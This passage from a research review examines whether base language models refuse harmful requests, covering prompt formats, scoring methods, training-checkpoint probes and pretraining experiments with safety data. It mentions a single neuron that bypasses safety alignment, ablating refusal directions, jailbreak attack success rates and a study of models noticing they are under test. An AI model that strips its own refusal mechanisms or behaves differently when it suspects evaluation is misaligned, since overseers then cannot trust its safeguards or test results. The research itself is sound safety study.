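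The Qwen models did about 60% better without worked examples, even though such examples normally help a base model by showing it what kind of text should come next. The Qwen team had used question-and-answer pairs from its chat models in pretraining, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the team joined each question to its answer as one piece of text. Web text also contains many questions followed by answers, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because Llama and DeepSeek models trained on it too and still needed a template.

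The result for DeepSeek-V3 is mild evidence that its developers did not use many instruction samples in pretraining, since a model trained on many would probably have answered more of the questions. But the test covered only mathematics, and a model that answers few bare mathematics questions could still have trained on many chatbot refusals.

Another test is whether a base model can follow a chat template. Success is reasonable evidence that the model has trained on text in that format. Failure is much weaker evidence that it has seen no instruction data. For example, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that another Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced "token-level gibberish" when given the chat template. They concluded that the chat format comes from post-training, and switched to prompts in ordinary words.

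Their conclusion about the format may well be correct, but it doesn't extend to instruction data. Each special token in a chat template enters the model as a vector of numbers, which training adjusts mainly when the token appears in the text. If developers store instruction data as plain text, these tokens never appear in training, and their vectors stay close to their random starting values. A prompt that contains the tokens is then something like noise to the model, even if the model would answer the same question in plain text. Olmo 3's mid-training data, which uses blank lines instead of chat markers, could produce this result.

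It is also a plausible explanation for Qwen3. Its developers list instructions among the kinds of synthetic text in pretraining, so the base model could have trained on a lot of instruction data without learning the template. The model's small size probably doesn't explain the gibberish, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B is less than a third as large and handled its template well.

| Instruction data in training | Likely response under the chat template | Likely response to a bare question |
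|---|---|---|
| None | Nonsense, or more text of the same kind | Often continues the text instead of answering |
| Stored with chat tokens | A direct answer | Often a direct answer |
| Stored as plain text | Possibly nonsense | A direct answer |

The first and third rows can look the same under the chat template, so a researcher testing for instruction data also has to try bare questions, and preferably several plain-text layouts. The template also affects measured refusal rates. If Kissane and colleagues had kept Gemma's official template, a phrase list would have scored most of the base model's nonsense output as "no refusal", and the model would have appeared to comply.

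### How the prompt changes the refusal rate

Prompt wording had the largest effect on Pythia. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only user and assistant labels, and 100% when the prompt also included Vicuna's opening passage, which had been left out for LLaMA 1. The passage describes a conversation with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and contains no instruction to refuse.

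The character that the prompt sets up may be part of the explanation. Several replies to the post noted that a base model predicts what would come next, and that an assistant who receives a harmful instruction might well decline. One commenter added that a "henchman" would probably be less scrupulous. On this view, a base model's refusal rate depends on the kind of speaker the prompt suggests, so the word "assistant", which appeared in all of the prompts tested, would partly explain the results.

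A second possibility is that the passage made Pythia decline nearly everything. The paper describes many of Pythia's responses as incompetent refusals, like LLaMA 1's, and reports no refusal rate for harmless requests under either prompt. Without that rate, neither the 100% nor the 13% can show that Pythia distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The 13% is also imprecise. If it came from 100 requests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

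Greedy decoding can exaggerate effects of this kind. To see how, split the probability of a refusal to a prompt $x$ into two steps:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = P(\text{refusal opening} \mid x) \times P(\text{declines} \mid x, \text{refusal opening}).$$

The experiment with forced openings suggests that the second factor is already high in base models, so the refusal rate depends mostly on the first. Suppose a model gives a refusal opening a probability of 40% and a helpful opening 35% for every request in a test set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable opening, so the measured refusal rate would be close to 100%. Random sampling would give about 40%. If a small change in the prompt swapped the two probabilities, the greedy rate would drop to about zero, but the sampled rate only to 35%.

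Real requests differ from one another, so the refusal rate would change less abruptly than in the example, but a large change in the rate under greedy decoding still need not reflect a large change in the model's probabilities. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into exact refusal rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's responses considerably. Qi and colleagues sampled their responses, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly with those from greedy decoding.

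### How scoring changes the refusal rate

Different scoring methods can also produce very different refusal rates from the same responses. The invented example below sorts 100 base-model responses into five kinds and shows which kinds each of three scoring methods would count as refusals.

| Kind of response | Number | Phrase match | Careful human reader | "Not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a stock phrase and declines | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
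| Opens with a stock phrase, then complies | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Declines in other words, such as "That's illegal" | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the request or wanders off | 25 | No | No | Yes |
| Complies | 40 | No | No | No |
| **Measured rate** | **100** | **25%** | **30%** | **55%** |

Phrase matching comes close to the human reader here only because two errors partly cancel out. It looks for phrases typical of chat models, so it will tend to miss refusals that sound like ordinary people, which matter most for the strong claim. The authors expected their method to miss some refusals, especially from base models, and regarded the number it did catch as the interesting result. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching less reliable for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and used a safety score instead.

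Harmfulness scores measure how much harmful material a model produces rather than how often it refuses, and they count incoherent text as safe. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses this kind of measure. It tests whether base models complete unsafe prompts, and reports rates of 44% for a standard base model and 11% for one trained on safer data. Some or all of that difference may come from responses other than refusals.

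### Which claim these tests support

Several teams, using different test sets, have found that released base checkpoints from several developers refuse some harmful requests. The exact refusal rates remain uncertain, but the results are enough to show that the behaviour exists.

Most of the models in these tests cannot support the middle claim, because their developers used instruction data in pretraining or have not published enough to rule it out. LLaMA 1 provides the best evidence for the claim. It refused about half of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, and its developers describe its training data as a mix of web scrapes, code, books and similar sources. Pythia's training data is easier to check, but its test result is weaker evidence because nobody reported how often it refused harmless requests.

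The same two models are relevant to the strong claim because people wrote nearly all of their training text. If a blunt "I can't" counts as refusing, LLaMA 1 shows that a model can learn to refuse from mostly human writing. The evidence is much weaker if the model has to decline because a request is harmful. The harmless requests were easy, so LLaMA 1 may have refused the harmful ones because it couldn't do them. Both models are small enough that almost any research group could check this by testing them on harmless but difficult requests.

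## Measurements across training checkpoints

Testing a finished base model can show that it refuses, but neither testing it nor looking inside it can show when in training it learned to. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, searched the chat versions of Qwen3 models for single neurons that control refusal. They then examined the same neurons in the base versions of four of these models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers a layer computes for each token.

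In the chat versions, the neuron responds to a harmful request at the template tokens around the start of the reply. In three of the base models it responds earlier, at harmful words such as "bomb" in the request, and in the largest it responds as the model begins to write. To capture both patterns, the team added the word "I" after each request and recorded the neuron's strongest response across all tokens. The values for harmful requests from JailbreakBench and harmless ones from Alpaca were largely separate. The team concluded that these neurons emerge during pretraining and that alignment training changes when they respond.

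The neurons distinguished the two sets of requests before post-training. But that period covers all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's pretraining, including its synthetic instructions and any unreported safety data the developers added. Such data is a realistic possibility, since a later Qwen base model refused 97.5% of harmful requests in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*. If the last few trillion tokens contained refusals, the neurons could have acquired their role during that stage. The finished base model would look the same either way, so only earlier checkpoints could show whether this happened, and no public ones are known for Qwen3.

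### Dating a change

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to tell whether a change happened before or after mid-training began. If a model already refuses at the last checkpoint before mid-training, the mid-training data can't have taught it to refuse. If refusals first appear in later checkpoints, the data is one possible cause, but so are the falling learning rate and the additional training. Timing can therefore rule out causes more easily than it can identify one.

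Researchers have used Olmo 3 7B more than any other model for this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) puts its first 5,000 training steps at 21 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. At that rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens of stage 1 took about 1.4 million steps. Given the sizes of the later stages, a checkpoint at 5.9 trillion tokens is at or very near the end of stage 1, one at 6 trillion is in or just past mid-training, and the finished base model is at about 6.1 trillion.

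Comparing one checkpoint from before mid-training with one from after may not be enough to show that mid-training changed refusal. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes "mode-hopping", in which a model's behaviour changes abruptly between pretraining checkpoints and later reverts just as suddenly. Averaging checkpoints does not remove the effect. If refusal behaves like this, a temporary swing could look like a result of mid-training.

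### Harmfulness directions in Olmo 3

One 2026 project tracked how Olmo 3 7B represents harmfulness through every stage of its training. The researchers used 39 checkpoints: 28 from stage 1, five from mid-training, two from the long-context stage, the finished base model and three post-trained versions. They took harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset in seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category and checkpoint, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and on harmless ones from Alpaca. They used activations from layer 15, where the direction worked best in the final chat model.

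To test a direction, they scored new prompts by how far they lay along it and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was close to its maximum of 1 at step 0, when the weights were still random.

A simplified calculation shows how a random network can do this. Suppose the network gives each word $w$ a random vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ of length one, and a prompt's activation $\mathbf{x}$ is the average of the vectors for its $n$ words. Let $f_{\text{harmful}}(w)$ and $f_{\text{harmless}}(w)$ be the word's frequency in the two sets of prompts. The difference of means is then

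$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{w} \bigl(f_{\text{harmful}}(w) - f_{\text{harmless}}(w)\bigr)\,\mathbf{e}_w.$$

Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the product of two different word vectors is close to zero. A new prompt with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ therefore scores

$$\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f_{\text{harmful}}(w_i) - f_{\text{harmless}}(w_i)\bigr).$$

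This only measures how typical the prompt's words are of the harmful set. It requires no understanding of harm, and would work equally well for telling recipes from car manuals.

The researchers suspected a shortcut of this kind and tried test sets that made it harder to use.

| Test prompts | Separation early in training |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets | Near the maximum, even at step 0 |
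| The same prompts rewritten in different words | AUC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, still near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmful requests, and copies with the harmful content replaced but the sentence structure kept | Near chance at step 0, then a fairly steady rise |
| Harmful requests, and paraphrases of those harmless copies | High again at some early checkpoints |

The last row shows that sentence structure can also reveal the answer. The third row is the best evidence that the model learns something about harm, because the two sets differ in little else. The rise starts in stage 1, before Ai2 added any instruction data. The measurement on Qwen's neurons did not use such closely matched sets. JailbreakBench and Alpaca differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as harmfulness, so wording might explain some of the separation there too.

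The directions also changed during training. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions, and similarity fell gradually within a phase and steeply between phases. The checkpoints formed three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and post-training. In all seven categories, the largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning.

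The shift around mid-training is harder to date. The last stage-1 checkpoint in the series is from step 900,000, and stage 1 continued for another 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens. Any change between that checkpoint and the first one from mid-training could have happened in either stage. On the rewritten prompts, the AUC jumped at the start of mid-training and of the long-context stage, but it also jumped at around steps 80,000 and 200,000, when the type of data had not changed.

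### Steering the final model with early directions

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They added multiples of each direction to the activations of the finished chat model and had a judge model label the responses as refusals, compliance or incoherent text. Half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless. The unmodified model refused about 31% of all the prompts.

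Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the model incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from checkpoints starting around step 100,000, about 7% of the way through stage 1, changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably. Directions from post-training checkpoints were far more powerful, and even small multiples of them could raise refusals sharply.

Adding a direction also changed the refusal rate much more than subtracting it did. Adding it sometimes made the model refuse nearly every request, which must have included harmless ones, since these made up half the set. Subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only a little. If harmfulness were the only thing that triggered refusal, subtraction should have lowered the rate more.

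So by step 100,000, long before mid-training, Olmo 3 has a representation of harm that resembles the one its chat version will later use. But the model that refused in this experiment was the chat model, which Ai2 had already trained to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that the model at step 100,000 would refuse anything.

### Personas that form early

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for character traits instead of harmful requests, studying four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the team described a character called Alex, for example as malicious or kind, and let the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do with a lost wallet. GPT-4.1 mini scored the continuations, and the team kept those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended trait. The persona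 vector is the difference of means between the two versions of Alex.

Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The method needs coherent text, so the underlying representations may have formed earlier. Vectors from early pretraining could steer the finished chat model. Their effect was 3 to 10 times as large as that of two kinds of control, random vectors and vectors computed after shuffling the labels, which had almost no effect. The traits developed at different rates. Evil was close to its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

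These results fit what the team calls the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training brings out one of them. One of these characters could be an assistant who declines harmful requests, but the study didn't test such a persona. A model can write about a malicious Alex without ever declining a request.

By the count above, the last three checkpoints in the series, at 5.9, 6 and 6.1 trillion tokens, fall respectively at the end of stage 1, around the end of mid-training and at the finished base model. They are therefore well placed to show the effect of mid-training. But when the team compared how well vectors from different periods transfer to later models, it grouped everything from 5 trillion tokens onwards as "midtraining", so the comparison can't show any difference between the three.

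The team repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, the first at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training. The broad pattern was the same, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The change in the evil vectors may coincide with Apertus's cooldown on new data, which began after its checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens. But the team tested no checkpoints between 10.6 and 13.1 trillion tokens, and the learning rate was falling while the data changed.

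### Moral probes before and after mid-training

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses probes to study moral content. The easy test compares pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where one word is enough to tell them apart. The harder test limits this shortcut by using mild words whose moral meaning depends on context, such as when someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

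These harder pairs come in four types. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no key words with the others. A classifier that only counted words got about 60% right on this test.

| OLMo 2 1B checkpoint | Stage | Accuracy on the unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Before training | 55% |
| Step 5,000 | Stage 1 | 78% |
| Step 36,000 | Stage 1 | 83% |
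| Finished base model | After mid-training | 85% |

Steps 0 to 36,000 cover roughly the first 76 billion tokens, all in stage 1. Accuracy rose only two more percentage points over the rest of stage 1 and all of mid-training, so mid-training made little net difference to this ability, at least as the probe measures it.

For Olmo 3 7B, the study covers 20 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814, the end of stage 1, and none from mid-training. It used only the easy pairs. Probes reach high accuracy on such pairs very early (about 95% by step 4,000 in OLMo 2 1B), so accuracy can't change much after that. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and recorded how much noise was needed to bring accuracy below 60%. In Olmo 3, this amount roughly doubled during stage 1. The increase is weak evidence of progress, because the amount of noise needed also depends on how large the activations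 are. In OLMo 2 1B, correcting for size removed most of the later change.

### Why recognising harm is not refusing

Together, these results make a good case that Olmo models distinguish harmful from harmless content well before mid-training. This distinction helps a model predict the next sentence of a court report, a thriller or a forum argument, and much of this text contains no refusals. A model could therefore learn the distinction without learning most of what refusal requires.

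A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must somehow represent the difference between them, but a model that represents the difference may still answer both, or respond to both with nonsense.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, separated refusal from the ability to recognise moral content by removing the refusal direction from the chat version of Olmo 3 7B. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its accuracy in judging whether actions were right or wrong barely changed (73% against 75%), and a probe could still identify moral content every time.

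A second experiment swapped parts of the model's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping the 16 main directions of its moral representation reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Most of what drives refusal in this model therefore seems to lie outside its moral representation, though the sample was too small to firmly establish the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, so refusal and moral judgement are less separate in that model.

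The moral representation and the refusal direction also developed differently in Olmo 3. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The moral representation at step 1,000 already had a cosine of 0.87 with its final pretraining form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees. The base model's nearest equivalent to a refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. That is about twice what a matched random direction would reach, so the base model has a weak precursor of the final mechanism.

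The study measured this precursor at 13 checkpoints, and its cosine similarity with the final direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. All 13 checkpoints are from the long-context stage, which follows mid-training, so the model had probably already seen curated refusals. The precursor's origin is therefore unclear. It could date from early in stage 1 or from the 100 billion tokens before these checkpoints.

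The low cosine may also be partly due to format. The chat model's refusal direction is defined at a chat-template token, and Ai2 left such tokens out of Olmo 3's mid-training data. A base model could have learned to refuse in plain text and still lack a similar direction at that position. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, by contrast, *Base LLMs refuse too* found that a direction from the chat model could induce or suppress refusals in the base model. The results may differ because the model families had different training data, or because the two studies tested for a shared mechanism in different ways.

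### The missing measurement

The simplest way to find out whether mid-training teaches refusal is to count refusals just before and just after it. No published study seems to do this. The table shows how many checkpoints each series has in each part of training.

| What the series tracks | Model | Stage 1 | Mid-training | Long-context stage and finished base | Post-training | Refusal rate of base checkpoints |
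|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness directions | Olmo 3 7B | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Not measured |
| Persona vectors | Olmo 3 7B | 15 | About 1 | 1 | 3 | Not measured |
| Moral probes, harder pairs | OLMo 2 1B | 37 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not measured |
| Moral probes, easy pairs | Olmo 3 7B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Precursor of the refusal direction | Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | Not measured |
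| Refusals | OLMo 2 1B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Measured once |

The last row comes from *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026). The finished base version of OLMo 2 1B refused few of 60 harmful requests from AdvBench, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them. OLMo 2's mid-training mix contains a lot of instruction data but no safety dataset, so this is some evidence that instruction data alone doesn't make a small model refuse. The evidence is weak if the requests were in a chat format unfamiliar to the base model. The series also has no stage-1 checkpoint, so the base model's low refusal rate could also mean that mid-training reduced refusals.

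In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 prompts from safety benchmarks to five pretraining checkpoints and the released base model, and collected eight responses to each prompt. They were studying whether a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be under test, which happened in only about 1.2% of cases at the last pretraining checkpoint. Although they had responses from the pretraining checkpoints, they compared refusal rates only during post-training.

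The responses are public, so someone could score the earlier ones for refusal without running any models. The scores would need careful interpretation, because many of the early responses may be too incoherent to count as either refusal or compliance. The prompts required reasoning in a special format, and the share of responses that followed it rose from zero to 68% over pretraining.

A test designed for this question would be better and would still take little compute. It could use several checkpoints from the end of stage 1, several from mid-training, and the last one before the long-context stage. Each checkpoint would receive the same harmful requests in several plain-text formats, along with easy and difficult harmless requests.

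The test would need more than the usual 100 requests. If a model refuses a share $p_1$ of $n$ requests before mid-training and $p_2$ afterwards, the standard error of the difference is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

as long as the two sets of responses are independent or tend to agree. For a rise from 20% to 30% on 100 requests, this gives a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, so the rise could be due to chance. With 500 requests the margin falls to about 5 points. Using the same requests at each checkpoint should reduce it further.

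If Olmo 3 refused selectively at the end of stage 1, that would directly support the middle claim. If refusals rose only during mid-training, the next step would be to run the same test on one of the larger OLMo 2 models. If only Olmo 3 showed the rise, the leading explanation would be the safety examples that its mid-training mix probably contains, although the two models' mixes differ in other ways, such as Olmo 3's reasoning traces.

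## Experiments that add instruction or safety data early

A series of checkpoints can show when a model's behaviour changed, but not what caused the change. To find out whether one kind of data causes refusal, researchers have to train models that differ only in that data. Several teams have done this, some with ordinary instruction examples and others with safety examples. None set out to explain refusal in released base models, so they mostly measured other things, such as benchmark scores or how often a model produces harmful text.

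### Instruction data in small models

To compare mid-training mixes, Liu and colleagues trained models for about 61,000 steps on C4, a web corpus from 2019. Partway through, they replaced some of the web text with one of five mixes: code, mathematics, FLAN, general questions and answers, or higher-quality web pages. A control model trained only on C4 for the same number of tokens. The team then fine-tuned every model on each of four datasets, using five random seeds.

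FLAN made up 5% of the mix from step 40,000 on, which came to about 2.2 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the model's training tokens. It made almost no difference, even on LIMA, a fine-tuning dataset of general questions with carefully written answers. LIMA seems the most likely of the four datasets to benefit from instruction data, but the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on it was 3.316 both with and without FLAN.

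Liu and colleagues explain why some mixes help more than others by how close they are to the fine-tuning data. For a mix $M$ and a fine-tuning dataset $T$, they define the proximity advantage as

$$\text{PA}(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4}, T),$$

where prox compares how often individual tokens occur in two datasets. In the smallest model, this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. Code does well because it looks so different from web text. The measure would probably miss what matters about refusals, which put common words in a distinctive order.

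The team also varied when the new data began and its share of the mix, using code and the two smallest models. A mix with 80% code gave the best results when it began after 12 billion tokens, but did much worse than a 10% mix when it began after 105 billion, so raising the share did not make up for a late start. The last column below is calculated from the run's length of 128 billion tokens.

| Code begins after | Share of code | Code tokens in the whole run |
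|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion |

Results got worse from the first schedule to the last, even though the later ones included about 50% more code. The researchers suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on. A falling learning rate would have a similar effect, because later examples would change the parameters less. The safety experiments give some reason to doubt that refusals behave like code. If they did, a few refusals in mid-training would have less effect than the same number early on.

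### Olmo 3 with and without instruction data

Ettinger and colleagues compared two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, a model Ai2 released. One run included instruction and reasoning data and the other did not. Before any post-training, the model's average benchmark score was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without it, which is a good practical reason to include the data.

The comparison measured capability, not refusal. The two models would still be very useful for studying refusal, because they had the same stage-1 training but differ in the data suspected of causing it. Anyone with access to both models could test them on the same harmful and harmless requests in an afternoon.

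The instruction data presumably included the Tülu 3 chats, which probably contain safety examples. If the model trained with this data refused more often, the cause could therefore be the instruction format, the safety examples, or both.

### Does instruction data without refusals produce refusal?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether instruction data in mid-training changes how often a base model refuses. The closest evidence comes from OLMo 2 1B, whose mid-training included a great deal of FLAN instruction data and no safety dataset. The base model refused few harmful requests, but nobody trained a matching model without FLAN, so FLAN's effect on the refusal rate is unknown.

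The effect could go either way. Four mid-training runs from one stage-1 checkpoint would separate these effects:

| Data added to the web text | Refusal rate on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $r_0$ |
| Instruction data with every refusal removed | $r_I$ |
| Refusals only | $r_R$ |
| Instruction data and refusals | $r_{IR}$ |

The difference $r_I - r_0$ is the effect of instruction data alone. It would be positive if the data brings out an existing habit and negative if the data mainly teaches compliance. A second quantity,

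$$(r_{IR} - r_I) - (r_R - r_0),$$

shows whether refusals have more effect when they appear among other instructions. If it were large and positive, a few thousand refusals in a chat collection could matter much more than the same refusals scattered among web pages.

OLMo 2's stage-1 checkpoint would be a good starting point. Four short runs of about 10 billion tokens each, the length Ai2 used to test candidate data for Olmo 3, would be enough for a first answer. The tests would also need easy and difficult harmless requests.

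### Building a base model from safer data

*Safety Pretraining* describes the effects of deliberately adding large amounts of safety data. The team trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a modified version of the data behind Hugging Face's SmolLM models: educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Classifiers scored the web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the team decided how to handle each document based on its score.

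- Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents that scored from 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. In one example, an archive page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes offers an alternative. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles, such as student and teacher, to make the dialogues more varied.
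- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct turned these refusal dialogues into articles on the ethics of the same subjects, which the team calls moral education.

The team also inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages during training. SafeBeam, a modified way of generating text, compares several possible continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

SafeLM is a base model by the usual definition, but it was trained on refusals that another model wrote for that purpose. This makes it a documented case of what critics suspected of Qwen and Gemma. When prompted with the openings of harmful texts, its base version completed them 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the ordinary data. Since the prompts were openings to continue, a model could pass by writing a warning instead of declining.

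The team tested the ingredients one by one on fine-tuned models. The figures are attack success rates and do not measure how often the base models refuse.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

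Before this test, every model had been instruction-tuned on data that included safety examples, then trained further on school mathematics problems. Right after instruction tuning, the standard and safety-pretrained models all complied with almost no harmful requests. The table therefore shows how well safety behaviour survived the mathematics training, but it doesn't show where that behaviour first came from.

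Adding refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points, and then adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. The paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but these figures only show that the model with every ingredient did best. The moral articles came from the refusal dialogues, so whichever of the two the team added first would probably have produced the larger drop.

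Training only on the safest documents made the model slightly worse than training on everything. The team thinks this happened because a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Strict filtering also removes refusals along with harmful answers. Either way, the result counts against the idea that filtering alone explains why some base models refuse.

### Changing when the safety data begins

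*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested when to add safety data. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The models began with only safe documents, and the team added the rewritten documents and refusal dialogues at different points. They ran each schedule with and without the harmfulness markers. The table shows how the base models ranked when they generated text in the ordinary way.

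| Safety data begins | Tokens before it begins | Tokens from then on | Safety of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 600 billion | In between |
| After 20% of training | 120 billion | 480 billion | Among the safest |
| After 60% of training | 360 billion | 240 billion | Among the safest |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | Least safe |

The paper generally recommends starting early. The clearest support comes from models that had been fine-tuned further, which did best when the safety data began at the start or after 20% of training. Base models using SafeBeam also did best with an immediate start, but when they generated text without it, starting later was at least as good.

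The runs used different amounts of safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. The model that switched to the new mix 60% of the way through pretraining saw less than half as many tokens of it as the model that had it from the start. It was still safer, so having more safety data cannot explain the ranking. Examples seen more recently in training may have more influence on what a model writes. The differences between the two middle schedules are harder to interpret, because there was apparently only one pretraining run per schedule and the error estimates come from sampling each model several times.

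Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell safe documents from harmful ones using the models' activations. The probes worked best on models that had trained on safety data from the start, especially with the markers, but these models were not the safest in ordinary generation. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3's checkpoints that a model can represent harm well without using that representation to behave safely.

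### Labels that tell a model to stop

*Beyond Safe Data* taught a model to check what it had just written and to stop if the text was harmful. It did this by adding safety labels to the pretraining data, without using refusals in the usual sense. The team divided each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small safety classifier labelled harmless segments "Safe" and harmful ones "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence. An end-of-document marker followed the label and category of each harmful segment.

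The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Labels followed every segment, so they probably made up a few per cent of the tokens. The base models' attack success rates were 9.89% without labels and 2.92% with them, measured on the same harmful openings that the SafeLM team had used. The version that reached 1.01% also included a short hint about the next segment's content.

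Early data clearly changed the base model here, before any fine-tuning. A search for refusal phrases would miss the change, because a model that stops in the middle of a harmful answer doesn't apologise or say that it can't help. Whether stopping counts as refusing is partly a matter of definition, but the result shows that a model can learn to break off harmful text through next-token prediction, without any examples of an assistant refusing a request.

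The rates are also hard to compare across studies. The ordinary model in *Beyond Safe Data*, at 9.89%, did slightly better than SafeLM's safety-trained base model, at 11%. But the ordinary model had trained on far fewer tokens, all from filtered educational pages, so it may just have been worse at writing anything harmful.

The effect on the base model did not last through ordinary fine-tuning. A model with labels in its pretraining data but not its fine-tuning data was no more robust than one trained without them. On one set of attacks, it complied with 60% of requests, compared with 36% for the model trained without labels. Labels in pretraining helped only when the fine-tuning data contained them too. With labels in both stages, the model complied with under 2% of requests in those attacks, compared with about 7% with labels in fine-tuning alone.

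A base model's safety behaviour can therefore disappear in the finished assistant. Robust refusal in an assistant also does not imply that its base model refused.

The paper's second experiment used models of 135 million parameters, trained on statements about an invented world of drugs and their effects. One version of the training data left out every statement that named a drug as the cause of a harmful effect. After fine-tuning, the model trained on this version could still work out many of the missing facts from those that remained, and it gave these harmful answers in 30.6% of cases under one kind of attack. A model can therefore acquire a behaviour that no document in its pretraining data demonstrates. The same could be true of refusals, so finding none in a corpus would not prove that a model trained on it will never refuse.

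### From the first token or only at the end

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison between early and late safety data. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and harm, and had a Qwen model use it to comment on training documents. Each comment is a first-person reflection of about 53 tokens that follows a special token marking the assistant's voice.

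The reflections went into about 10% of the documents: all those that a classifier rated as harmful, and a matching sample of harmless ones. They added 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55%, to the data for the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The team compared five versions:

- an ordinary model;
- a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents, because the team excluded them from the loss;
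- a model with reflections from the first token onwards;
- a model with the same reflections only in mid-training;
- a model with reflections at both points.

All five then went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which began with safety prompts.

Models trained with reflections from the start did best on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. Adding reflections only in mid-training made little difference on these tests. But models that got reflections only in mid-training resisted harmful requests under attack as well as or better than models that had them from the start. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals a model then learns in fine-tuning.

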